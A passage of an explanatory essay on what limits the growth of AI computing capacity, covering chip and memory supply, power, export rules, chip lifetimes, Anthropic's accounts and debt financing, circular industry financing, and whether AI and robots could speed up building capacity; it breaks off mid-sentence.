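Very few companies can do each step of making an AI chip. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan, uses these machines to print nearly all leading AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor into a finished package.

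Memory was perhaps the tightest of these limits in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A Micron executive called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. In October 2026, Li and Bye still treated memory as the limit on production.

So far, the industry has coped partly by taking memory from other products. The companies that make memory for AI also supply it for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI's demand pushed up prices for all of them in 2025. Chipmakers can move existing production to AI faster than they can build new factories, but that production is limited. New factories take too long to build to relieve a shortage noticed this year. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020, and volume production there began in late 2024.

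Better chips reduce the number of new factories needed. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that continues, the computing capacity added each year can grow by a factor of 2.5 annually while the number of new chips grows by a factor of only about 1.6. Chip designers also gained speed by using less precise numbers, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's output. The common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little is left to gain this way.

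### Electricity, sites and permits

AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves about 40% a year, so if computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year, power use grows about 1.8 times. Epoch AI notes that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. That implies power use growing about 1.7 times a year. At these rates, AI would need 14 to 18 times as much power in five years, an increase of more than a dozen times New York State's peak demand.

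Power supply could slow the growth of AI computing capacity, because power plants and transmission lines usually take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had no working chips in February 2025 and the computing power of about 280,000 H100 chips by October. Later projects may be slower, because companies start building where they can get power and may have to wait for a grid connection elsewhere. They can avoid some of the wait by running gas turbines on site, but then they depend on how quickly manufacturers can deliver the turbines.

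A single site can also need more power than its local grid can supply. The largest known site in early 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. The record for power at one site has since doubled every ten months, and at that pace it would pass 9 gigawatts in late 2028. Companies could keep each site below that by spreading chips over more sites. This is easy for inference, because each request needs only a small group of chips, but harder for training one very large model.

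Permits and local opposition affect individual sites, and a council that refuses a data centre may only send the project elsewhere. The largest site that Epoch AI lists as planned, Meta's Hyperion, should have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, less than 3% of the projected stock then. Cancelling it would barely change the total. Opposition could slow growth much more if it spread to most of the places with spare power, or if a national government limited construction.

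### Export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It partly loosened the rules later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict the sale of chipmaking machines and memory.

These rules have affected where chips go more than how many exist. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Smuggling makes up part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million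 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips it is barred from shipping to China to other buyers, so a sales ban hardly changes the world's total computing capacity. Restrictions on chipmaking machines probably do lower the total, because they hold back Chinese production that would have added to it. Chinese developers face a much tighter limit on how many AI instances they can run than the world figure suggests.

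### The scarcest input sets the pace

A working AI system needs a processor, memory, packaging, power and a building all at once, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose next year's memory is enough for 10 million chips, packaging for 12 million and new power for 15 million. Companies can then put only 10 million chips to work, even if they double the packaging. With 30% more memory, they can use 12 million, because packaging becomes the limit. Leopold's game managers faced the same pattern when they relieved one limit on a population and another took its place.

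In the long run, output grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. If the supply of memory grows 1.5 times a year while every other input grows 2.5 times, output growth will soon slow to 1.5 times a year, unless designers find ways to use less memory per unit of work. A forecast that extends the overall trend misses this slowdown, because it doesn't show up in the trend until the slowest-growing input becomes the scarcest.

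When an input runs short, its price rises, which encourages manufacturers to make more of it and designers to use less. The shortage may last only as long as it takes to build new chip factories or power plants. That takes years, so shortages are more likely to slow growth for a few years than to cap it permanently. Builders' budgets, which depend on revenue and investors, also limit growth.

### What happens if building stops

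AI chips usually last several years, but people in the industry disagree about how many. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across chips. A chip that is no longer competitive for frontier training can still run models for users, and many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

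Chips wearing out has little effect on total computing capacity while building continues. If chips last five years and sales grow 2.6 times a year, the chips retired each year amount to less than 1% of the new ones. Older chips become unimportant because newer ones outnumber and outperform them. In older data covering only Nvidia, Epoch AI found that past generations tended to fall below half of total capacity about four years after their introduction.

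If building had stopped at the end of 2025, capacity would have shrunk in one of two ways. With a constant wear-out rate δ of 0.2 per year, as in the earlier stock equation, the decline is smooth. If instead every chip works for exactly five years, the decline depends on when companies bought the chips:

| Years after building stops | Capacity left if δ is 0.2 | Capacity left if every chip lasts five years |
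|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 99% |
| 3 | 55% | 92% |
| 4 | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 37% | 0% |

Because sales had grown so fast, companies had bought two-thirds of the stock within the last year and over 90% within the last two. With fixed lifetimes, capacity would barely change for three years and then collapse. Actual capacity would probably fall between the two columns, because some chips fail early and owners can keep others running longer when they can't buy replacements.

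Computing capacity would keep rising for years even if the amount added each year stopped growing. If companies kept adding 13.3 million H100-equivalents a year, as they did in 2025, and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off in 2029 at about 67 million, more than three times its size at the end of 2025.

The scarcest input also affects when owners retire chips. Owners have reason to keep old chips running when chips are scarce, but when power is scarce, a new chip could do more computing with the same electricity. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, draws about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, while a B300 draws about 550. Replacing A100s with B300s would more than double a site's computing capacity without any new power. A shortage of electricity could therefore lead owners to scrap working chips early, and capacity could still grow for some time at sites that can't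 get more power.

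## How much of the new capacity does AI revenue pay for?

Customers who buy AI services pay for some of the new computing capacity. The money for the rest comes from the builders' other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, and from investors and lenders who expect AI to earn much more later. Capacity that customers pay for can keep growing even after investors lose interest.

### One developer's accounts

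Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in October and November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. The accounts show each step from running instances to new capacity.

Instances earn revenue by producing tokens. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

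Much of that revenue then pays for computing. In the third quarter, computing cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. It spent only $482 million on long-lived assets of its own in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

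Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand in the third quarter was higher than it expected. So it spent about $5 billion on capacity at short notice, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Such capacity costs much more, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter.

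Revenue per dollar spent on computing has changed quickly, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.70 in the third. Price cuts and discounts for new models alone cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The return factor, b, is therefore much less stable than writing it as a constant suggests.

Anthropic also orders capacity that its present revenue cannot pay for. By the end of September it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). This is roughly a year's revenue at the same rate, so Anthropic needs further growth to pay its staff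 as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the $895.4 billion.

Anthropic's costs are much more fixed than its revenue. Tully counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the October filing and found that 70% of that amount is in contracts Anthropic can't cancel. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

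Anthropic has so far kept most of its investors' cash in reserve. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That reserve makes its promises to pay landlords and chip suppliers more credible.

### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for this buildout.

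The largest part, $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors led by funds of the American investment firm Apollo lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the racks of chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which helped design the chips and profits when more of them are sold, guaranteed most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then cover what the protected lenders are still owed, up to about $29 billion. The debt has three parts:

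| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Suppose Anthropic defaults when it still owes $20 billion on the first two parts and $4 billion on the third, part B, and the racks sell for $10 billion. The lenders in the first two parts, who are protected, receive all $10 billion from the sale, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $10 billion they are owed. The lenders in part B get nothing.

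The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that difference as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. Investors who lent without any guarantee supplied only 13% of the total.

Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Despite Google's support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders charge this much because construction could be delayed and Google's support is limited.

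Borrowing lets a company support much more capacity with the same revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, before stock-based pay and charitable donations. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to save $34.5 billion for the chips. If it borrowed that sum at 6% interest and repaid it over five years, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year, which its profit would just cover. It would get the chips years earlier but would have to keep paying even if its revenue fell.

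Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence is strong for this deal, because lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in five months. But it comes from only one developer, and one that grew unusually fast. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. At the same price and with the same share guaranteed, that would require about $700 billion of chips and $600 billion of guarantees. Each new guarantee also makes the earlier ones less valuable to lenders, because a slump in AI could trigger many of them at once.

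### The industry's bill

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, twice the February figure but roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December 2026. Together, the two largest AI developers take in about $118 billion a year.

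Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at $381 billion in 2025 and $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. The developers' revenue equals about 16% of the 2026 figure.

Some of that spending is not for AI. Amazon builds warehouses, for example, and all five companies need ordinary servers and offices. They spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, and subtracting this leaves about $600 billion for AI in 2026. This estimate is rough, since some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and ordinary spending has probably grown since.

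The $600 billion also leaves out xAI and four smaller cloud companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. It leaves out the company that owns Anthropic's TPUs as well.

Double counting is a bigger problem for revenue. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 of it for computing. Adding the two companies' AI revenue gives $158, but the customer paid only $100. Cloud companies' income from renting chips to developers therefore shouldn't be added to the $118 billion. Developers' rent also shouldn't be added to the cloud companies' capital spending, because both pay for the same chips.

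The two developers also measure revenue differently. Axios reported in October 2026 that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, while OpenAI does not in its $50 billion figure. The $118 billion total also leaves out the cloud companies' income from their own AI products and from advertisements that AI helps to choose. That income could be large, but it is hard to separate from the rest of their revenue.

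### What return factor can revenue support?

In the formula for growth with a building delay, growth rate = ln(b)/τ, b is the factor by which capacity grows during the delay τ. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and the delay is 18 months, b is 2.6^1.5, or about 4.2, so for every 100 units of capacity running today, about 420 must exist in 18 months. With a delay of 12 months, the shortest of Anthropic's usual booking times, b would only have to be 2.6.

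With revenue alone, far fewer than 420 units would be running after 18 months. At a wear-out rate of 0.2 per year, about 74 of the original 100 would still be working. To grow 2.6 times a year, the industry must add units at a rate of about 116 a year for every 100 running, of which 20 replace worn-out chips. If both developers spend 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic does, they cover about 11% of the $600 billion. That pays for about 13 of those 116 units a year, or 20 in 18 months. Together with the 74 still working, that makes 94, so b is 0.94 and capacity would slowly shrink.

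Anthropic's accounts give a second estimate, based on the capacity that revenue can rent rather than buy. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times its spending on computing, so it could have rented about 1.7 times as much computing at the same price if it had spent all its revenue on it. After paying its other costs, it could have rented about 1.25 times as much.

| Source of money | b over 18 months | Growth in capacity |
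|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the observed growth rate | 4.2 | 2.6 times a year |
| Both developers, 58% of revenue | 0.94 | 0.96 times a year |
| Both developers, all revenue | 1.08 | 1.05 times a year |
| Twice the developers' revenue, to allow for other AI income | 1.42 | 1.26 times a year |
| Anthropic, renting with what is left after other costs | 1.25 | 1.16 times a year |
| Anthropic, renting with all its revenue | 1.7 | 1.4 times a year |

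These are rough estimates, but none of them comes close to 4. The industry figures would be about 0.26 higher if no chips wore out in the first 18 months, which is plausible because most of them are new. Cheaper computing would raise the figures more. If the price of renting a unit of capacity halved over the delay, Anthropic's figures would double to 2.5 and 3.4, but rental prices rose in early 2026.

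Revenue per unit can also rise, as it did for Anthropic in early 2026. Analysts expect the five companies to spend more than $900 billion in their 2028 financial years. If $155 billion of this is again for other purposes and developers still spend 58% of their revenue on computing, developers would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue to pay for the rest. Their revenue would have to multiply by 3.3 each year for two years. OpenAI's recent growth is far too slow for this, but Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which would still multiply its revenue by 4.7 in a year.

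Whether borrowed money belongs in b depends on why lenders provide it. If they lend more when instances earn more, the loans are part of the feedback, and b may be about 4. If they lend because they believe in AI, regardless of this year's revenue, the loans are outside funding, like the constant I in the stock equation. The loans for Anthropic's buildout fit neither description well, because the lenders were relying on revenue that did not exist yet.

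### Who supplies the rest

Most of the remaining money still comes from the large technology companies' older businesses. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, used to cover nearly all of their building. Epoch AI fitted trends to the same five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

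The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the quarter in which the cash-flow trend starts. Adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter. The five companies pay for data centres upfront, but all were still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost over each centre's working life.

Capital spending seems to have overtaken operating cash flow at least as early as Epoch AI predicted. Epoch's trends had this happening at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but The Next Web reported in October 2026 that building had already pushed both companies' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) below zero. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative long before. Its capital spending reached 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is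 catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Those reports don't give a combined third-quarter figure for all five companies, but only Microsoft was on a trend that would have kept its free cash flow above zero for much longer.

If both trends continued for a year after capital spending reached the level of operating cash flow, spending would be 38% higher than cash flow, and outside money would have to pay for 28% of the spending. After two years, outside money would have to pay for 48%.

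Companies have already begun to raise that money. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that new debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, when their total debt was about $700 billion. Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares in June, although about half was meant mainly for taxes on employees' share awards.

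The five companies have also promised about $820 billion in future lease payments that don't yet appear as debts in their accounts. Other owners borrow to build the leased data centres, so part of the buildout doesn't show up in the five companies' capital spending. Oracle's promised payments alone are almost three times its planned annual capital spending. In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to one step above the level it considers speculative.

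A loss of outside funding would slow the buildout but not necessarily stop it. If the five companies spent all of their operating cash flow on building, their spending could still grow 23% a year without outside funding. Over the past few years, each dollar of capital spending has bought about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. If that continued, the amount of capacity added each year could be about 1.8 times the amount added the year before. Managers would have to put everything their older businesses earn into data centres while lenders were losing confidence in them, and shareholders might object.

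### Money that goes in circles

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google also guarantees part of the rent on Anthropic's data centres and received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the company developing Lake Mariner.

Such ties can make an industry appear to have more customers than it does. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it renting that company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue, its share price rises and it can borrow more to build. No outside customer has paid anything yet. In the stock equation, the $10 billion belongs to I, but it looks like sN in the accounts.

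Anthropic's revenue is not mainly of this kind. Its business customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. OpenAI depends more on investors. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

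Even when the revenue is real, the ties between these companies expose one company to several losses at once. If Anthropic's customers left, Google would lose, at about the same time, rental income, the value of its shares in Anthropic and the money it had promised to Fluidstack's lenders. According to Reuters, the Bank of England in late November described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread to others. Because the financing is opaque, a lender to one data centre may not know how many other debts depend on the same guarantor.

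### Can optimism justify itself?

On another reading, spending ahead of revenue is how the revenue comes to exist. The economist Ricardo Caballero worked out when high valuations and heavy investment can justify each other. In the model in Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, capital grows at the rate

growth rate of capital = ψ·ln(q) − δ

Here q is the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it, and ψ is how strongly investment responds to that ratio. If ψ were 2 and the depreciation rate δ were 0.2, investment at a q of 1.1 would just replace the capital that wears out, and a q of 1.8 would multiply capital by 2.6 each year.

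Heavy investment normally reduces its own returns. A second warehouse earns less than the first if there are no extra workers to staff it. AI capital can do the work of people, so adding it also adds labour. In the model, returns therefore stay level until AI reaches some limit on data, computing or organisation. Income shifts from wages to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The growing supply of savings eventually lowers the return that investors demand.

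With both effects, the economy can have three balance points: a stable one with little capital and no AI, a stable one with a lot of capital and AI in full use, and an unstable one between them. If investors become optimistic, q can rise overnight, and the resulting boom can carry the economy past the unstable point, so that the boom they expected does happen.

If investors stop believing in the high level, q falls, building slows and the economy returns to the low level, which confirms their expectations. Faster obsolescence or more expensive borrowing can remove the high balance point altogether. The boom also can't happen if building is so hard that capital barely responds to high valuations, or so easy that new supply quickly brings valuations down.

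Caballero's model shows that such a boom is possible, but it doesn't show whether the present one qualifies. In the model, interest rates stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only after AI has moved a good deal of income from workers to owners. Builders that borrow for five years may have to repay or refinance before rates fall.

Wachter and Wachter infer the builders' expectations from their spending. They calculate that the planned investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, assuming companies invest only up to the point where the last dollar breaks even. This is a useful measure of how much the builders are betting, but weaker evidence that they will succeed, because the same calculation would have implied good prospects in any earlier boom, including the one in telecommunications.

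### What happened to the fibre

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. At its peak, this investment reached about 1.5% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. They put AI spending at 2.4% in 2026, although they divide the five companies' worldwide spending by US GDP alone.

Suppliers helped pay for that boom too. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to telecom companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Some network owners swapped capacity with each other and recorded the swaps as revenue.

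Internet traffic roughly doubled every year around 2000, but many builders had planned for it to double every few months. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Capacity therefore grew faster than revenue, even though traffic was growing fast. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002, and the equipment makers lost much of what they had lent.

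The fibre stayed in place, and new owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. Much of the cable lay unused for years before internet companies gradually filled it with video and other traffic, at prices that early investors could never have accepted. The telecom companies had built real carrying capacity, but it filled too late to repay those investors.

Surplus AI chips would lose their value much sooner than fibre, which can work for decades. FactSet estimates that computing hardware makes up about 60% of the five companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Buildings, power supplies and grid connections would outlast a slump, but they make up a shrinking share of the spending. For now, even chips three to six years old rent and resell well. FactSet attributes this partly to the shortage of computing capacity, which a glut would end.

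## Could AI labour build the capacity?

People still do most of the work of creating new computing capacity. They write the software that runs on the chips, design the chips, and build the factories, power plants and data centres. If AI did more of this work, each dollar would buy more capacity, and AI would raise the limit on its own growth through its labour as well as its earnings.

AI labour could expand computing capacity by getting more output from existing chips, designing better ones, or making and installing more of them. A better program can reach every data centre within days, while a chip factory takes years to build. How quickly AI labour could raise K therefore depends on which of these jobs it can do.

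### Getting more from existing chips

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with an automatic test, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a rule the agent found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year. The agent also made one of Gemini's training routines 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It takes days to do this kind of tuning, which used to take experts weeks.

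Saving 0.7% is worth a lot of money to Google, but it happens only once. Capacity that grows 2.6-fold a year rises by 0.7% in less than three days. Software can keep pace with construction only if it continues to produce new savings.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, draws on studies showing that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model to a given standard every 9 to 16 months. People made most of these improvements. Each one tends to be harder to find than the last, and some common algorithms already take as few steps as theory allows. Reducing the computation needed for training raises the carrying capacity, K, only if owners move the freed chips to inference.

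### Designing better chips

AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit on Google's TPU chips. Google removed them from an upcoming TPU after tests confirmed that the circuit still gave the right answers. A year later, engineers were regularly using the agent to design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The agent also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Substrate, a company developing chipmaking technology, used it to speed up simulations of how light prints circuits.

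Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much these changes improve a whole chip, so their effect on K is unknown. It will also be gradual, because a better design does not improve chips already installed. Suppose every chip made from today were 10% faster. If capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, new chips make up 62% of the total at the end of the year, so the improvement raises the total by about 6%. A 10% gain in software would raise the total by 10% as soon as owners installed it.

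### Making and installing more chips

AI has done the least so far in physical work. About 4 million robots work in factories, and that number took six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note estimates that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

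Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI can now control robots that see what they are doing. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples. Wiring a data centre is much harder because the layout differs from site to site and the workplace changes as the building goes up.

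For chip factories, *GATE* uses an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to the first chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the delay for each kind of improvement and how far it could go before it met physical limits:

| Improvement | Main delay | Possible increase in effective computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 3 months to train a new model | about a trillion times |
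| Better chips | many months to produce them in quantity | about a million times |
| More chips | years to build factories | about 100,000 times, using energy on Earth |

Effective computing is computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency. The software estimate is the least certain and the least relevant to the carrying capacity, K. It covers only training, and assumes that AI could first learn as efficiently as a human brain and then ten million times more efficiently. A model that learned that efficiently would be much more capable, but might need as many chips to run as before.

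Present technology accounts for only about a hundredfold of the million-fold estimate for chips. The rest would require chips that use nearly as little energy as physics allows. Energy also limits the number of chips. *GATE* sets a similar limit by assuming that computers could use at most 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With the most efficient chips possible according to its sources, that much energy would support about 300 million times the capacity installed at the end of 2025.

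### When does the loop sustain itself?

Davidson and colleagues argue that software, chip design and chip production could each form a self-sustaining loop. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they then write even better software. Better chips run more AI engineers, who design better chips. Robots build factories that make chips and more robots.

Such a loop speeds up if doubling the input more than doubles the output. For software, the input is all the research done so far, and the output is efficiency. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This number corresponds to the exponent θ in the stock equation, where growth accelerates if θ is above 1.

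The range of estimates allows both a rapid acceleration and a quick slowdown. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount it does grows in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so ten doublings take 6.3 years instead of ten. At 0.4, the second doubling takes 2.8 years and the third takes eight.

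Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that progress in software alone would accelerate. For chip design they put the chance at about 65%, because each doubling of hardware research has historically yielded roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. Those gains came partly from more laboratories and equipment, so they expect less from extra thinking alone.

They give chip production about 80%, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if the robots also improve, they can build more than twice as many. They give all three loops together about 90%. These estimates are judgements and leave out regulation and conflict, either of which could stop construction.

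The loop most likely to succeed is also the slowest. In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a short burst, then stalls until chip design and construction catch up. Capacity would then depend on factories again, although far better AI would help build them.

### How fast could robots double?

Even before robots can do the physical work, AI could direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI advises them and coordinates whole projects. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The threefold gain is doubtful, because the best firms may owe part of their lead to equipment and location, which advice can't supply.

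Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can do all the physical work, the number of robots could at first double in about a year. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturers, which each year produce value equal to about half the worth of their plant and machinery. If all of that value were new plant and machinery, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve the time.

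Their other method is to estimate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid working day and night could do the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it would earn back its cost in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, which lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour shortens it to about one year. This method is weaker because a robot that paints houses can pay for itself without helping to make another robot. Davidson and Hadshar also put less weight on it, and they call the whole paper a rough research note.

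Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure with better data. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and producers reinvested all their output. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays included. If half of the output went to human consumption, it would double every 20 months.

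Today's economy contains few of the machines that such growth would need. In Binder's simulations of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. AI's power use now doubles about every 15 months, so AI would have to take a growing share of the supply in the meantime. All of these estimates assume that AI can already do any cognitive job, including controlling the robots.

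Robot production could then accelerate. In many industries, costs fall by half each time production has doubled a few times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots' growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of their number. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar reject such speeds and suggest a shortest doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. But that comparison leaves out the chip factories that robots would need, and the machines that improve most slowly could hold back all the others.

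### What GATE assumes

*GATE* models computing, automation and investment together. AI performs tasks and increases economic output, and part of that output pays for more computing and research. AI trained with more computation can do a larger share of human tasks. Past a certain point, every tenfold increase in training computation automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.

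In the equation for effective computing, software improves the whole stock, new chips add to it, and 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If software efficiency doubled every year, it would grow at a continuous rate of 0.69, compared with the 0.30 lost to wear and obsolescence. Effective computing would then grow by nearly half each year, even if nobody bought another chip and the number of chips shrank.

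*GATE* also makes rushed construction more expensive. The cost per unit of new capacity is the normal price multiplied by

((1 + x)^χ − 1)/(χx)

where x is the capacity added in a year, as a share of the existing stock and scaled by a constant for how hard expansion is. The exponent χ is above 2. If the constant is 1 and χ is 3, adding 20% to the stock costs 1.2 times the normal price per unit, and adding 160% costs about 3.5 times. AI labour could reduce this penalty by helping suppliers to expand, but the model has no separate term for that.

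Early results that Epoch AI published with the model suggest that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Much of this spending comes before AI does much useful work, because investors in the model foresee the returns. Economic growth in the model reaches 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year.

Epoch AI warns against reading these results as forecasts. With the model's default settings, the world immediately spends 20% of its output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. The five largest builders planned to spend $755 billion in 2026, less than 4% of that. The model has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so companies don't compete or misjudge demand. It also assumes AI can replace workers in every task without needing robots, which leaves out the difficulty of automating physical work, probably the slowest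 kind to automate.

### One slow step holds back the rest

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work in a project and does it m times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

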